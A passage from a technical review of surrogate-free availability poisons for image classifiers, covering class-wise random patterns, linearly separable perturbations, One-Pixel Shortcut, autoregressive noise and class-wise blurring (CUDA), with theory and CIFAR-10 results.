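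The patterns of other classes hardly interfere. Two independent patterns typically project onto each other by $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.05 for CIFAR-10, compared with the signal of 3.0.

The ratio also equals the L2 length of the pattern divided by σ. Tao and colleagues' uniform patterns have a length of about 1.0, which gives a ratio of about 4. At a length of 0.5 the ratio is 2, so image content will often obscure the pattern. This fits the uneven results at that budget.

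The projection uses $v$, which the trainer does not know, but gradient descent can find it. For a linear classifier, this happens in the first step. Suppose all the weights start at zero and the classes are equally large. The first step then changes the weights for each class in proportion to the average image of that class minus the average of all images. The class average contains the pattern at full strength, so the new weights contain the pattern too, along with any natural differences between the class averages.

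### The theorem for high dimensions

Zhu and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem in 2023. They proved that a linear classifier can label the whole dataset of perturbed images correctly. This is a stronger claim than linear separability of the perturbations alone, which Yu and colleagues had measured earlier, because the image content is still present.

The conditions are as follows. The dataset has $N$ images in $C$ classes, with $d$ colour values between 0 and 1 in each image. Each class has one pattern, and every value in it is $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ with equal probability, independently of all the others. The perturbed dataset is then linearly separable with probability at least

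$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

The proof uses the patterns themselves as the classifier's weights, so each class's score is the image's projection onto that class's pattern. Zhu and colleagues bound the chance that image content moves any score by $d\epsilon^2/3$ or more, and the chance that two patterns overlap by $d\epsilon^2/4$ or more. If neither happens, the correct class scores above $2d\epsilon^2/3$ and every other class scores below $7d\epsilon^2/12$, so the classifier labels every image correctly. Both chances shrink exponentially as $d$ grows.

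For the datasets in these experiments, though, the bound is too loose to be useful. CIFAR-10 has $N$ = 50,000, $C$ = 10 and $d$ = 3,072. With ε = 8/255, the formula gives a lower bound on the probability of about −845,000, which guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, the bound exceeds zero only when each image has at least around 250,000 colour values, equivalent to a photograph of about 290 × 290 pixels. At CIFAR-10's resolution, the owner would need a perturbation budget of about 73/255 to get a bound above zero, and anyone could see a perturbation that large. The bound is loose partly because it covers every possible image, including ones far brighter than typical photographs.

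In 2023 Zhu and colleagues added random patterns to CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and used the patterns as classifier weights, as in the proof. This classifier labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed images correctly. A linear classifier trained on the clean images reached only 46.53% accuracy on them.

They also proved a version for block patterns, in which the number of blocks $k$ replaces $d$ in the exponents, so the guarantee needs very many blocks and does not cover Regions-4 or a 16-block pattern. In their 2023 tests, however, a trained linear classifier fitted 67.85% of CIFAR-10 images with 16-block patterns at 1/255, 89.06% at 2/255 and 99.87% at 8/255.

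Blocks would also have ranked below pixel-by-pixel noise under the simple projection argument. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so their contributions do not cancel within a block, and the spread from image content is much larger. But a trained classifier can find better weights than the pattern itself. It might compare pixels across a block edge, where the pattern changes abruptly and a photograph usually does not.

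### Which feature training prefers

The theorem proves that some weights separate the perturbed classes, but not that training will find them or that a network will use the pattern instead of the image content. ResNet-18 can fit clean CIFAR-10 from image content alone, so it has at least two ways to reduce the loss on the perturbed data. If it used both equally, its accuracy on clean images might fall much less than if it relied only on the pattern.

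Research on simplicity bias supplies part of the missing argument. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments on artificial data in which one feature was linear but noisy, while the others predicted the label perfectly but had a more complicated shape, with the classes alternating in seven bands. Fully connected networks relied only on the linear feature and had a 5% error rate, which a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not improve. According to the review of earlier work in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks relied on a linear feature rather than a more complex one even when the linear feature separated the classes by a smaller margin. This matters for poisons because a faint pattern creates only a small margin.

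Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that, on linearly separable data, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the direction that separates the classes, however many complex features are also present. Together with the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, this suggests why networks learn random patterns instead of image content, although ResNet-18 is much deeper than the networks in the proof.

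Tao and colleagues also mention gradient starvation as a possible cause. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct class's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct label. Once the pattern has raised $p$ to 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of its maximum, leaving almost no signal for learning the image content. The same mechanism could explain why networks reach lower peak accuracy on poisons they learn quickly.

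Neither idea fully explains the results for pixel-by-pixel noise. In the 2022 tests, clean test accuracy rose to 66.58% before falling, but it should have stayed low from the start if networks always learned the simplest feature first. A linear classifier achieved only 46.53% on clean training images, so ResNet-18 must have learned non-linear image features before it began relying on the linearly separable pattern. Regions-4 perturbations are also linearly separable, yet accuracy with them never passed 24.51%, so linear separability does not determine how soon a network starts relying on a pattern.

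The structure of convolutional networks may be responsible. A linear classifier weighs all 3,072 colour values of an image at once, but a 3 × 3 convolution filter covers only 27. Over 27 values, the ratio from the projection example drops from about 7 to 0.65, so the image content outweighs the pattern within a single filter's window. The network has to combine many filters to recognise pixel-by-pixel noise. A solid block of colour is the same across most filter positions, which may make it easier to learn.

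Shifting pixel-by-pixel noise by even one pixel produces a pattern that barely correlates with the original. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that random crops and flips can easily destroy the linear separability of a perturbed dataset, although a two-layer network could still fit the data. Tao and colleagues had used cropping and mirroring in 2021, and their random patterns still worked.

Separability does not predict another result from the 2021 tests. Adding random noise of up to 8/255 to the images during training raised accuracy under P5 from 10.12% to 27.56%. In the projection example, noise of that size increases the spread by less than 1%, so the pattern should have been just as easy to find. The same noise raised accuracy by only about one percentage point for the optimised class-wise patterns P3 and P4.

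## 2021 to 2022: synthetic linearly separable perturbations

Random class patterns are linearly separable because of how the data owner makes them. Optimised perturbations are not guaranteed to be, since most attacks give each image its own perturbation and their objectives do not include a linear classifier. Yu and colleagues nevertheless found in 2021 that a linear classifier can predict the class from nearly all of these perturbations. They then generated synthetic linearly separable perturbations (LSP) from random numbers to test whether such noise would work as a poison, and presented both results in 2022 at KDD, a data-mining conference.

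### Fitting a linear classifier to the noise

Yu and colleagues generated perturbations for CIFAR-10 with the official code of four optimised attacks. They first plotted the perturbations with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. Perturbations of the same class formed tight clusters, whereas the clean images of different classes were mixed together.

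They then labelled each perturbation with the class of its image, scaled it to length 1 and trained two simple classifiers on the perturbations, one linear and one with a single hidden layer of 30 units. The table gives the percentage of training examples that each classified correctly in these 2021 tests.

| Training examples | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
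| DeepConfuse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NTGA | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 100.0% | 100.0% |

DeepConfuse made its noise with an eight-layer U-Net, NTGA with a three-layer convolutional network and the other attacks with ResNet-18, so the result is not specific to one architecture. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 and also got 100% for REM, which Yu and colleagues had not included.

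All the surrogates used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input, so the surrogates might have imposed linear structure on the noise. Yu and colleagues checked this in 2021 by replacing ReLU with Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and regenerating the error-minimising and adversarial perturbations. The linear classifier scored 100.0% on the error-minimising noise, 92.7% on the untargeted adversarial noise and 100.0% on the targeted adversarial noise.

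The control rules out ReLU as the cause, at least for those two attacks. It does not rule out the broader possibility that networks of either kind behave roughly linearly over small changes to an image. A linear surrogate shows how that could produce separable noise. If the surrogate gives class $k$ the score $w_k\cdot x$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

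$$\nabla_x L=\sum_k \big(p_k-[k=y]\big)\,w_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The image affects this gradient only through the probabilities. Early in training the probabilities are all about equal, so every image of a class gets almost the same gradient and therefore almost the same noise.

The formula may also explain why the untargeted adversarial perturbations scored lowest. An untargeted attack on a well-trained surrogate can push images of one class towards several wrong classes, and images of several classes towards the same wrong one. This is only a plausible explanation, because real surrogates are not linear. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggested in 2023 that separable noise is an easy solution for an optimiser to find, but left the reason open. In 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced deep surrogates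 entirely with linear classifiers.

### Making separable noise from random numbers

The four attacks all produced separable noise, but this does not prove that separability causes the damage. To test whether it does, Yu and colleagues needed separable noise that had no connection to a network or to the images. They adapted a method that Isabelle Guyon had devised for a 2003 benchmark on variable selection, which scatters points around the corners of a hypercube, a cube in any number of dimensions.

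For a CIFAR-10 image and patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the generator works as follows:

1. Lay a grid of patches over the image. The number of patches along each side is 32/8 + 1 = 5, so the grid has 25 patches and needs 25 numbers.
2. Pick an unused vertex of a 25-dimensional hypercube for each class. There are $2^{25}$, or about 33.6 million, to choose from.
3. For every image, draw 25 numbers from a normal distribution.
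4. Multiply them by a 25 × 25 matrix of random numbers. Each class has its own matrix, so the 25 numbers vary together in a different way in each class.
5. Add the coordinates of the class's vertex.
6. Copy each of the 25 numbers into an 8 × 8 patch. The patches form a 40 × 40 square, from which the owner cuts a 32 × 32 piece.
7. Scale the piece to LSP's L2 budget, a length of about 1.30, and add it to an image of that class.

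Steps 3 to 5 amount to one line. For image $i$ with label $y_i$,

$$u_i=z_iA_{y_i}+c_{y_i},\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $c_{y_i}$ is the vertex and $A_{y_i}$ the mixing matrix. All images of a class share $c_{y_i}$, and the term $z_iA_{y_i}$ differs from image to image. The program needs the image size and the number of images in each class, but not the images themselves, and it finishes within seconds on one processor core.

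The published pseudocode specifies an image's width and height but does not mention colour. If the three colour channels share the same 25 numbers, the patches are shades of grey. If each channel has its own, the generator needs 75 numbers and the hypercube has $2^{75}$ vertices. Later descriptions of LSP refer to blocks of colour, which suggests that the channels have separate numbers. The pseudocode also does not specify where the crop in step 6 starts. A crop from the corner of the square would keep exactly 16 whole patches and discard the other nine.

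Guyon's type of generator is a standard tool. The function *sklearn.datasets.make_classification* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, also draws normally distributed clusters around the vertices of a hypercube. The user sets the hypercube's side length, which determines whether the classes overlap. Yu and colleagues say only that this length should be reasonably large.

With large enough sides, assigning each point to its nearest vertex recovers the class, and this rule is linear. The squared distance from a point $u$ to vertex $c_k$ is

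$$\|u-c_k\|^2=\|u\|^2-2\,c_k\cdot u+\|c_k\|^2 .$$

The term $\|u\|^2$ is the same for every class, so the nearest vertex is the one with the highest value of $2c_k\cdot u-\|c_k\|^2$, which a linear classifier can compute. The same argument applies to any class-wise patterns. If no two classes share a pattern, the nearest-pattern rule separates them perfectly, which is why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues called their separability trivial in 2023.

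Yu and colleagues chose an L2 budget to keep the variation within each class. They do not explain further, but a cap on each value could erase much of that variation. If the cap trimmed most patches to its upper or lower limit, images of the same class would have nearly identical perturbations.

### How well it worked

In 2021 Yu and colleagues compared LSP with six optimised attacks, including two that the sections above do not cover, TensorClog and gradient alignment. ResNet-18 reached these accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

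| Training data | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 94.69% |
| Gradient alignment | 56.65% |
| TensorClog | 48.07% |
| NTGA | 33.29% |
| DeepConfuse | 28.77% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.93% |
| LSP | 13.54% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 6.25% |

LSP ranks first or second depending on how one treats accuracy below chance. Yu and colleagues consider the accuracy closest to random guessing (10%) the best result, and by that measure LSP narrowly beats adversarial poisoning, at 3.54 points from chance against 3.75. If lower accuracy is always better, adversarial poisoning wins easily.

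Small gaps in this table mean little, because results for the same attack vary between papers. Tao and colleagues measured 15.76% for DeepConfuse in 2021, 13 points below the figure in this table. LSP did worse in a 2023 test by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who got 25.75% with the same budget and network. The safer conclusion is that noise made without a network or any images reached the same range as the stronger optimised attacks.

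Yu and colleagues also tested LSP on four architectures and four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers and, like CIFAR-10, has ten classes. CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset have 100 classes each, so random guessing gives 1% accuracy. Each cell shows accuracy in the 2021 tests, first after training on clean data and then after training on data with LSP.

| Dataset | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
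|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.4% → 18.1% | 96.2% → 8.0% | 96.4% → 7.8% | 96.7% → 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% → 28.3% | 94.7% → 13.5% | 94.8% → 14.9% | 95.0% → 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.5% → 10.9% | 74.8% → 9.0% | 75.2% → 8.4% | 76.5% → 7.6% |
| ImageNet subset | 79.1% → 10.7% | 79.7% → 11.0% | 82.4% → 10.8% | 82.9% → 14.7% |

Accuracy fell sharply in every case, but on the 100-class datasets the networks stayed well above chance. On the ImageNet subset they classified 10.7% to 14.7% of clean images correctly, more than ten times the rate of random guessing, so they had evidently learned something from the photographs.

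VGG-11 kept the highest test accuracy under LSP on three of the four datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-10, where it reached 28.3%. This may be due to the learning rate rather than the architecture, because Yu and colleagues trained VGG-11 with a rate of 0.01 and the other three networks with 0.1.

LSP reduced DenseNet-121's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.6%, the lowest of the four networks. DenseNet-121 was the only network on which Tao and colleagues' random patterns had failed in 2021. The new result is consistent with the suggestion that they failed because the perturbations were too small, with an L2 length of 0.5 compared with 1.30 for LSP. It doesn't confirm this, because LSP also uses patches instead of pixel-by-pixel noise.

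Stopping early would not have helped the trainer much. In the 2021 training curves, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images stayed low throughout training under LSP, without the early peak that occurs with class-wise pixel noise. The network also learned poor features. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained the last layer of LSP-poisoned networks on clean images in 2023, accuracy reached at most 43.31%, about seven points more than with an untrained network.

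LSP resembles the coloured blocks of the previous section, which also kept peak accuracy low. When cropped from the corner, it has the same layout as the 16-block pattern, which left ResNet-18 at 20.32% accuracy in 2022, between the two measurements for LSP.

### Whether separability is enough

Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is sufficient for an availability poison to succeed, but their wording varies. In the introduction to an anonymous draft, *What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* (2022), they call linear separability sufficient and "not only necessary". In the introduction to the published version, they apply the same words to creating a shortcut, a looser idea, although they still make the claim about linear separability in a later section heading.

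The evidence from four linearly separable attacks could not establish that separability is necessary, and autoregressive noise turned out to work without it.

Linear separability is not strictly sufficient for a poison to work either, because it does not depend on the size of the perturbations. The diagnostic test scales every perturbation to length 1 before fitting the classifier, so dividing them all by a million would leave the score unchanged but make the poison harmless.

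Tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues in 2022 provide a realistic example. Class-wise random noise lost almost all its effect on ResNet-18 when they halved its L2 length from 1.0 to 0.5, although it was perfectly separable at both lengths. So the claim must at least require that the perturbation be strong enough for the network.

Yu and colleagues also found that LSP's noise did not work as a poison without the patches, even though it was still linearly separable. In 2021 they tested a simpler version on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, drawing 3,072 numbers per image and using each one for a single colour value. With the other settings unchanged and the usual random crops and flips during training, accuracy on clean images stayed high.

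They attribute the difference to augmentation. Copying each number into a patch gives neighbouring pixels the same value, as in natural images, which they suggest may be why patched noise survives cropping and flipping.

A rough calculation supports part of this. The usual crop for CIFAR-10 shifts the image by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 81 possible positions. When an 8 × 8 patch moves by two pixels, three quarters of it still covers its old place. Averaged over all 81 positions, and ignoring the image edges, about 52% of pixels keep their original value. With independent noise in every pixel, the pattern matches its original only when the shift is zero, which is one of the 81 positions.

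Patched noise also held up under stronger augmentation. The 2021 experiments covered four methods: Cutout blanks out a square of the image, Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and Fast AutoAugment applies combinations of transformations that a search has selected. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

| Augmentation | LSP | Error-minimising noise |
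|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 10.6% | 18.9% |
| CutMix | 17.7% | 32.3% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 24.4% | 41.6% |
| Mixup | 39.5% | 57.4% |

LSP was the stronger poison in every row. Yu and colleagues call it "still highly effective" under all four methods, but this somewhat overstates its effect under Mixup, where the network recovered nearly 40% accuracy.

### Why class-wise pixel noise works and this noise does not

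Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because Tao and colleagues' random patterns also varied from pixel to pixel, yet they worked in 2021 when the trainer cropped and mirrored the images. What follows is inference, since Yu and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of noise.

Crops and flips turn one class-wise pattern into 162 versions (81 positions times two orientations). With 5,000 images per class, each version occurs about 31 times per pass through the data, which is often enough for a convolutional network to learn its features. Because the network's filters slide across the image, a filter that responds to a fragment of the pattern will respond wherever the crop moves it. The network can therefore still use the pattern after augmentation has made the perturbed images hard to separate linearly, as Zhu and colleagues found in 2023.

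Unpatched LSP noise also contains a pattern that all images of a class share, the vertex $c_y$. A random vertex of a 3,072-dimensional hypercube centred on zero is a random choice of plus or minus for each colour value, just like class-wise random noise, so augmentation should affect both in the same way. Unlike class-wise random noise, the LSP perturbation has a second part, $zA_y$, which differs between images and uses some of the budget.

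The size of that second part depends on how many numbers the generator draws. Let $m$ be that count, $h$ half the side of the hypercube and $a$ the typical size of an entry in the mixing matrix. Each coordinate of the shared part has size $h$. Each coordinate of the individual part is a sum of $m$ random products, so its typical size is $a\sqrt m$. The ratio of individual to shared noise is

$$\frac{a\sqrt m}{h}.$$

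Removing the patches raises $m$ from 25 (or 75, with separate colour channels) to 3,072. If $a$ and $h$ stay the same, the ratio grows by a factor of 11 (or 6.4). The final step then scales the whole perturbation to the same length as before, so the shared pattern accounts for less of that length.

If the individual part is a third as large as the shared part in the patched version, the shared pattern has a length of 1.23 out of a total of 1.30. Without patches, its length drops to 0.34, or to 0.55 if the patched version used 75 numbers. Both lengths are close to 0.5, the length at which class-wise random noise stopped working on ResNet-18.

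The perturbations would remain separable throughout. Two random vertices differ in about half their coordinates, so the distance between them is about $h\sqrt{2m}$, while the spread of the points in that direction is about $a\sqrt m$. Both grow with $\sqrt m$, so their ratio, $\sqrt2\,h/a$, does not change. In the example, the distance between vertices is more than 20 times the typical spread, with or without patches.

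On this account, unpatched noise fails partly because most of its length is variation that does not help a network predict the class, and the linear test cannot detect this. But the account assumes the one-third ratio, and it does not show that the patches are unimportant. Training on unpatched noise without crops and flips would help separate the explanations. So would keeping the augmentation but shrinking the mixing matrix until the shared pattern has the same length as in the patched version.

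### What variation within a class protects

Yu and colleagues kept the individual part, even though it may weaken the poison, because if every image of a class had the same pattern, one leaked original would expose the pattern of the whole class. They expect the data to come from many contributors, any of whom might still have an original photograph.

With LSP, subtracting a leaked original from its released copy gives the perturbation of that one image, which doesn't exactly match the others in its class. How much this helps again depends on the size of the individual part relative to the shared part. If the individual part is a third as large, subtracting the leaked perturbation from the rest of the class cancels nearly all of the shared pattern. Those images then have in common only the individual part of the leaked image's perturbation, with a length of about 0.41 instead of 1.23. Averaging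 the perturbations from ten leaked images before subtracting would reduce this length to about 0.13.

More variation would make a leak less useful to the trainer, but at a fixed budget it would also weaken the shared pattern that a network learns. LSP's variation seems to have been modest. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cited LSP alongside class-wise random noise in 2022. In 2023 they listed it among the sample-wise poisons, but they also trained a linear classifier on the released images alone, and the classifier's weights nearly matched the original perturbations. A trainer can therefore estimate the patterns without any leaked photograph.

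## 2022 to 2023: single pixels, autoregressive noise and convolution filters

Random class patterns and LSP spread faint noise over the whole image. Three surrogate-free poisons from 2022 and 2023 alter images in other ways. One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel by a large amount. Autoregressive perturbations use the same rule to generate noise for every image in a class, but the noise differs from image to image. CUDA blurs the images of each class with a filter specific to that class and adds no noise.

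### One-Pixel Shortcut

In *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues reduced the poison to one pixel per image. The data owner chooses a pixel position and a colour for each class, then sets that pixel to that colour in every image of the class.

A good target colour is far from the original colour, and about equally far in all the images. For a pixel at position $(i,j)$ and a target colour $\xi$, the change to one image is the sum over the three colour channels:

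$$D=\sum_{c=1}^{3}\big|x_c(i,j)-\xi_c\big|$$

The score of a candidate is the mean of $D$ over the images of the class, divided by the variance of $D$. The search has three steps:

1. Pair every position in the image with each of eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are either 0 or 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, so each class has 8,192 candidates.
2. Calculate each candidate's score from the images of the class, and keep the highest.
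3. Overwrite that pixel in every image of the class, and leave the labels alone.

Suppose a class has four greyscale images, and their brightness at one position is 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Turning this pixel black changes it by 0.8 on average with a variance of 0.005, for a score of 160. Turning it white changes it by 0.2 on average with the same variance, for a score of 40. At a second position the values are 1, 1, 1 and 0.4. Turning this pixel black changes it by 0.85 on average, which is more than at the first position, but the variance is also higher, at 0.0675, so the score is only about 13. The search therefore picks black at the first position.

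The search needs no network, but it does need the images, unlike the generators for random patterns and LSP. In the 2022 tests, ResNet-18 reached 15.56% accuracy with the pixels chosen by the search, compared with an average of 50.67% over ten runs with a random position and colour for each class.

Position matters more than colour. In 2022, Wu and colleagues found that ResNet-18 reached 46.22% accuracy when they kept each class's position but used random colours, and 85.34% when they kept the colour but varied the position. The full method has only eight colours for ten classes, so the network needs the position to tell some classes apart.

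The pixel worked on every network in the 2022 tests. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121's accuracy fell to 11.45%, and that of two small vision transformers fell to about 18%. Making the network bigger did not prevent the drop, as WideResNets with 0.37 million to 146 million weights all scored between 14.74% and 21.75%. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, where the altered pixel is one of 50,176, ResNet-18 fell from 76.18% to 9.68%.

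One-Pixel Shortcut does not limit how far its single pixel may change, but the perturbation is not large by every measure. A pixel that goes from black to white changes three values by 1 each, so the L2 length is √3, or about 1.73. Noise that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has almost the same length, 1.74. Wu and colleagues call the one-pixel change imperceptible, while Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, describe it as noticeable.

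Concentrating the change also makes the poison fragile. Cutout sometimes blanks out the pixel, and the network then has to use the rest of the image. Error-minimising noise has the opposite weakness, since it covers the whole image but fails under adversarial training. Wu and colleagues therefore combined the two by adding error-minimising noise to CIFAR-10 and then setting the chosen pixels. They called the result CIFAR-10-S. The combined set is not surrogate-free, because the noise comes from a ResNet-18 surrogate. ResNet-18 reached these accuracies in the 2022 tests:

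| Training method | Error-minimising noise | One-Pixel Shortcut | CIFAR-10-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.58% | 15.56% | 16.67% |
| Adversarial training | 83.02% | 11.08% | 10.61% |
| Cutout | 25.83% | 61.68% | 24.38% |
| RandAugment (random image transformations) | 51.66% | 71.18% | 39.62% |

Altering more pixels is another option that needs no surrogate network. In a 2022 experiment, altering three pixels per class lowered accuracy under Cutout from 61.68% to 25.42%, but the change is easier to see.

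### Autoregressive perturbations

In an autoregressive process, each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones. In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used such processes to fill an image with noise. Each value depends on the eight others in a 3 × 3 window that ends at its own position:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}$$

The coefficients $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_8$ are the rule. Each class has three rules, one per colour channel. For CIFAR-10, the data owner generates the noise as follows:

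1. Draw eight random coefficients for a rule and scale them so that they add up to 1. Discard the rule if its values grow without limit or if its noise is too similar to that of an earlier rule.
2. For each image, take a 36 × 36 grid and fill the first two rows and columns with fresh random numbers from a normal distribution.
3. Slide the window from left to right and top to bottom, and calculate each bottom-right value from the other eight.
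4. Cut off the first four rows and columns, which removes the random start and leaves 32 × 32 values.
5. Repeat this for the other two channels, scale the whole perturbation to an L2 length of 1.0 and add it to the image.

The owner has to search for the rules only once, because they do not depend on the images.

A smaller version with a 2 × 2 window shows how the rule leaves a pattern in the values. The first row and column of each grid are random, and every other value is computed from three neighbours: the one to the left, the one above, and the one diagonally above and to the left. In class A, the new value is left plus above minus diagonal. In class B, it is above plus diagonal minus left.

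$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&2\\3&2&4\\0&-1&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad A_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&2&-1\\-1&1&-2\\1&3&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad B_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&2\\3&-2&4\\0&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ belong to the same class but do not match in any of their nine cells. $A_1$ matches $B_1$, which is from a different class, in seven cells, partly because they have the same start. A cell-by-cell comparison would therefore group $A_1$ with $B_1$.

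A convolution filter can test the rule directly. Its weights are the coefficients of the rule, with −1 in the place of the new value:

$$f_A=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying each 2 × 2 window by these weights and summing the products gives rule A's predicted value minus the actual value. The result is 0 for all four windows of $A_1$ and all four of $A_2$. For $B_1$, the results are 4, −4, −6 and 6.

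In 2022 Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a small classifier on this principle, setting all its weights by hand instead of training it. It has ten 3 × 3 filters, one for each class. For each filter, the classifier replaces negative results with zero, then subtracts the largest result in the grid from 1 to get the class's score. It predicts the class with the highest score. In the small example, class A scores 1 on $A_1$ and −5 on $B_1$. The classifier correctly labelled 5,000 noise samples from each of ten rules.

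The trainer's network receives the noise added to a photograph, and filters respond to the photograph too. But filtering is linear, so adding the noise does not change the matching filter's output. That filter's weights add up to zero, so its output is close to zero wherever the photograph is nearly uniform, as in a clear sky. The other classes' filters still respond to the noise there.

### How well autoregressive noise works

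One set of ten rules was enough for three datasets with ten classes: SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has larger photographs. In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared this noise with class-wise random noise of the same L2 length, 3.0 for STL-10 and 1.0 for the others. ResNet-18 reached these accuracies:

| Dataset | Clean data | Autoregressive noise | Class-wise random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
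| SVHN | 96.40% | 6.77% | 9.68% |
| STL-10 | 83.65% | 11.65% | 72.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.62% | 11.75% | 18.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.30% | 4.24% | 73.90% |

The difference was just as large across architectures. On CIFAR-10, the six convolutional networks in the 2022 tests reached accuracies between 9.24% and 15.17% after training on autoregressive noise. Random class patterns left VGG-19 at 81.98% and EfficientNet at 86.89%, but reduced a DenseNet to 9.96%. Tao and colleagues' random patterns had half the length of these, so the DenseNet result supports the idea that theirs failed on DenseNet-121 because they were too faint.

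A vision transformer reached 19.66% accuracy with autoregressive noise, compared with about 41% under each of two optimised attacks made with a ResNet-18 surrogate. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues were surprised, because they had designed the noise for convolutions. However, their transformer cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches, and its first layer computes weighted sums of the values in each patch. A 3 × 3 filter fits inside a patch, so the transformer can also check whether pixels follow the autoregressive rule.

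The rule also persists under augmentation. Every crop of the noise still follows it, and flipping only mirrors it. With Cutout, CutMix or Mixup, ResNet-18 still scored between 11.23% and 11.90% in 2022.

Sharing a rule instead of a pattern gives some protection if a clean original leaks. A trainer could calculate the eight coefficients for each channel from the noise on that one image. But the noise on the other images started from different random numbers, so subtracting the first image's noise would not clean them.

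A few of the noise's values exceed the usual cap of 8/255. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scaled the noise down to fit the cap in 2022, ResNet-18's accuracy rose to 20.49%. Sufficiently strong adversarial training restored nearly all the accuracy it gives on clean data. The network also learns something about the photographs before it comes to rely on the rule. In the 2023 experiments by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, clean test accuracy peaked early and then fell to chance, and retraining the last layer on clean images raised it to as much as 58.73%.

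### CUDA: a different blur for each class

Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, replaced added noise with blurring. The name stands for "Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset" and has nothing to do with Nvidia's software platform. The data owner proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a small square filter for each class from a secret random seed. One randomly chosen weight is 1, and the others are random numbers between 0 and a blur parameter $p_b$.
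2. Replace every pixel in the images of that class with the sum of its neighbourhood, weighted by the filter.
3. Divide each image by its largest value, so that all values stay between 0 and 1.

For CIFAR-10, the filters are 3 × 3 and $p_b$ is 0.3. The eight smaller weights add to 1.2 on average, so the neighbours together count for slightly more than the pixel with weight 1. For the larger ImageNet photographs, the filters are 9 × 9 and $p_b$ is 0.06.

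A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Take the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, which form an edge between a dark and a bright area. Let the filter for class A be [0.1, 1, 0.1] and the filter for class B be [0.3, 1, 0.3]. After blurring and dividing by the largest value, the four middle pixels are:

| Filter | Dark area | Dark side of edge | Bright side of edge | Bright area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
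| None, only divided by the largest value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Class A | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Class B | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The uniform areas are the same in every row, and only the sharpness of the edge indicates the class. The change also depends on the photograph, because blurring would not alter an image without edges.

This is what Sadasivan and colleagues mean by a multiplicative change. An image is a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail, and a convolution multiplies each wave by a factor that depends on its frequency. For the filter $[a,1,a]$ and a wave of frequency $\omega$, the factor is $1+2a\cos\omega$. With $a$ = 0.3, the filter multiplies uniform areas by 1.6 and the finest detail by 0.4. With $a$ = 0.1, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. Because each class has its own filter, each also has its own ratio of fine detail to coarse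 shape.

In 2023, ResNet-18 trained on blurred images reached clean test accuracies of 18.48% on CIFAR-10, 12.69% on CIFAR-100 and 8.96% on the ImageNet subset. Kim and Sandoval-Segura got 23.25%, 17.33% and 2.68% with the same filter settings in 2024. CUDA changes the images much more than the other poisons do, but it was not the strongest under standard training. In the comparison by Sadasivan and colleagues, error-minimising noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 13.20%.

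In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues blurred all of CIFAR-10 with one filter to measure how much accuracy falls just because blurry training images contain less detail. ResNet-18 still reached 90.47%, compared with 94.66% on clean data, so most of the poison's damage must come from using a different filter for each class.

### What the CUDA theorem proves

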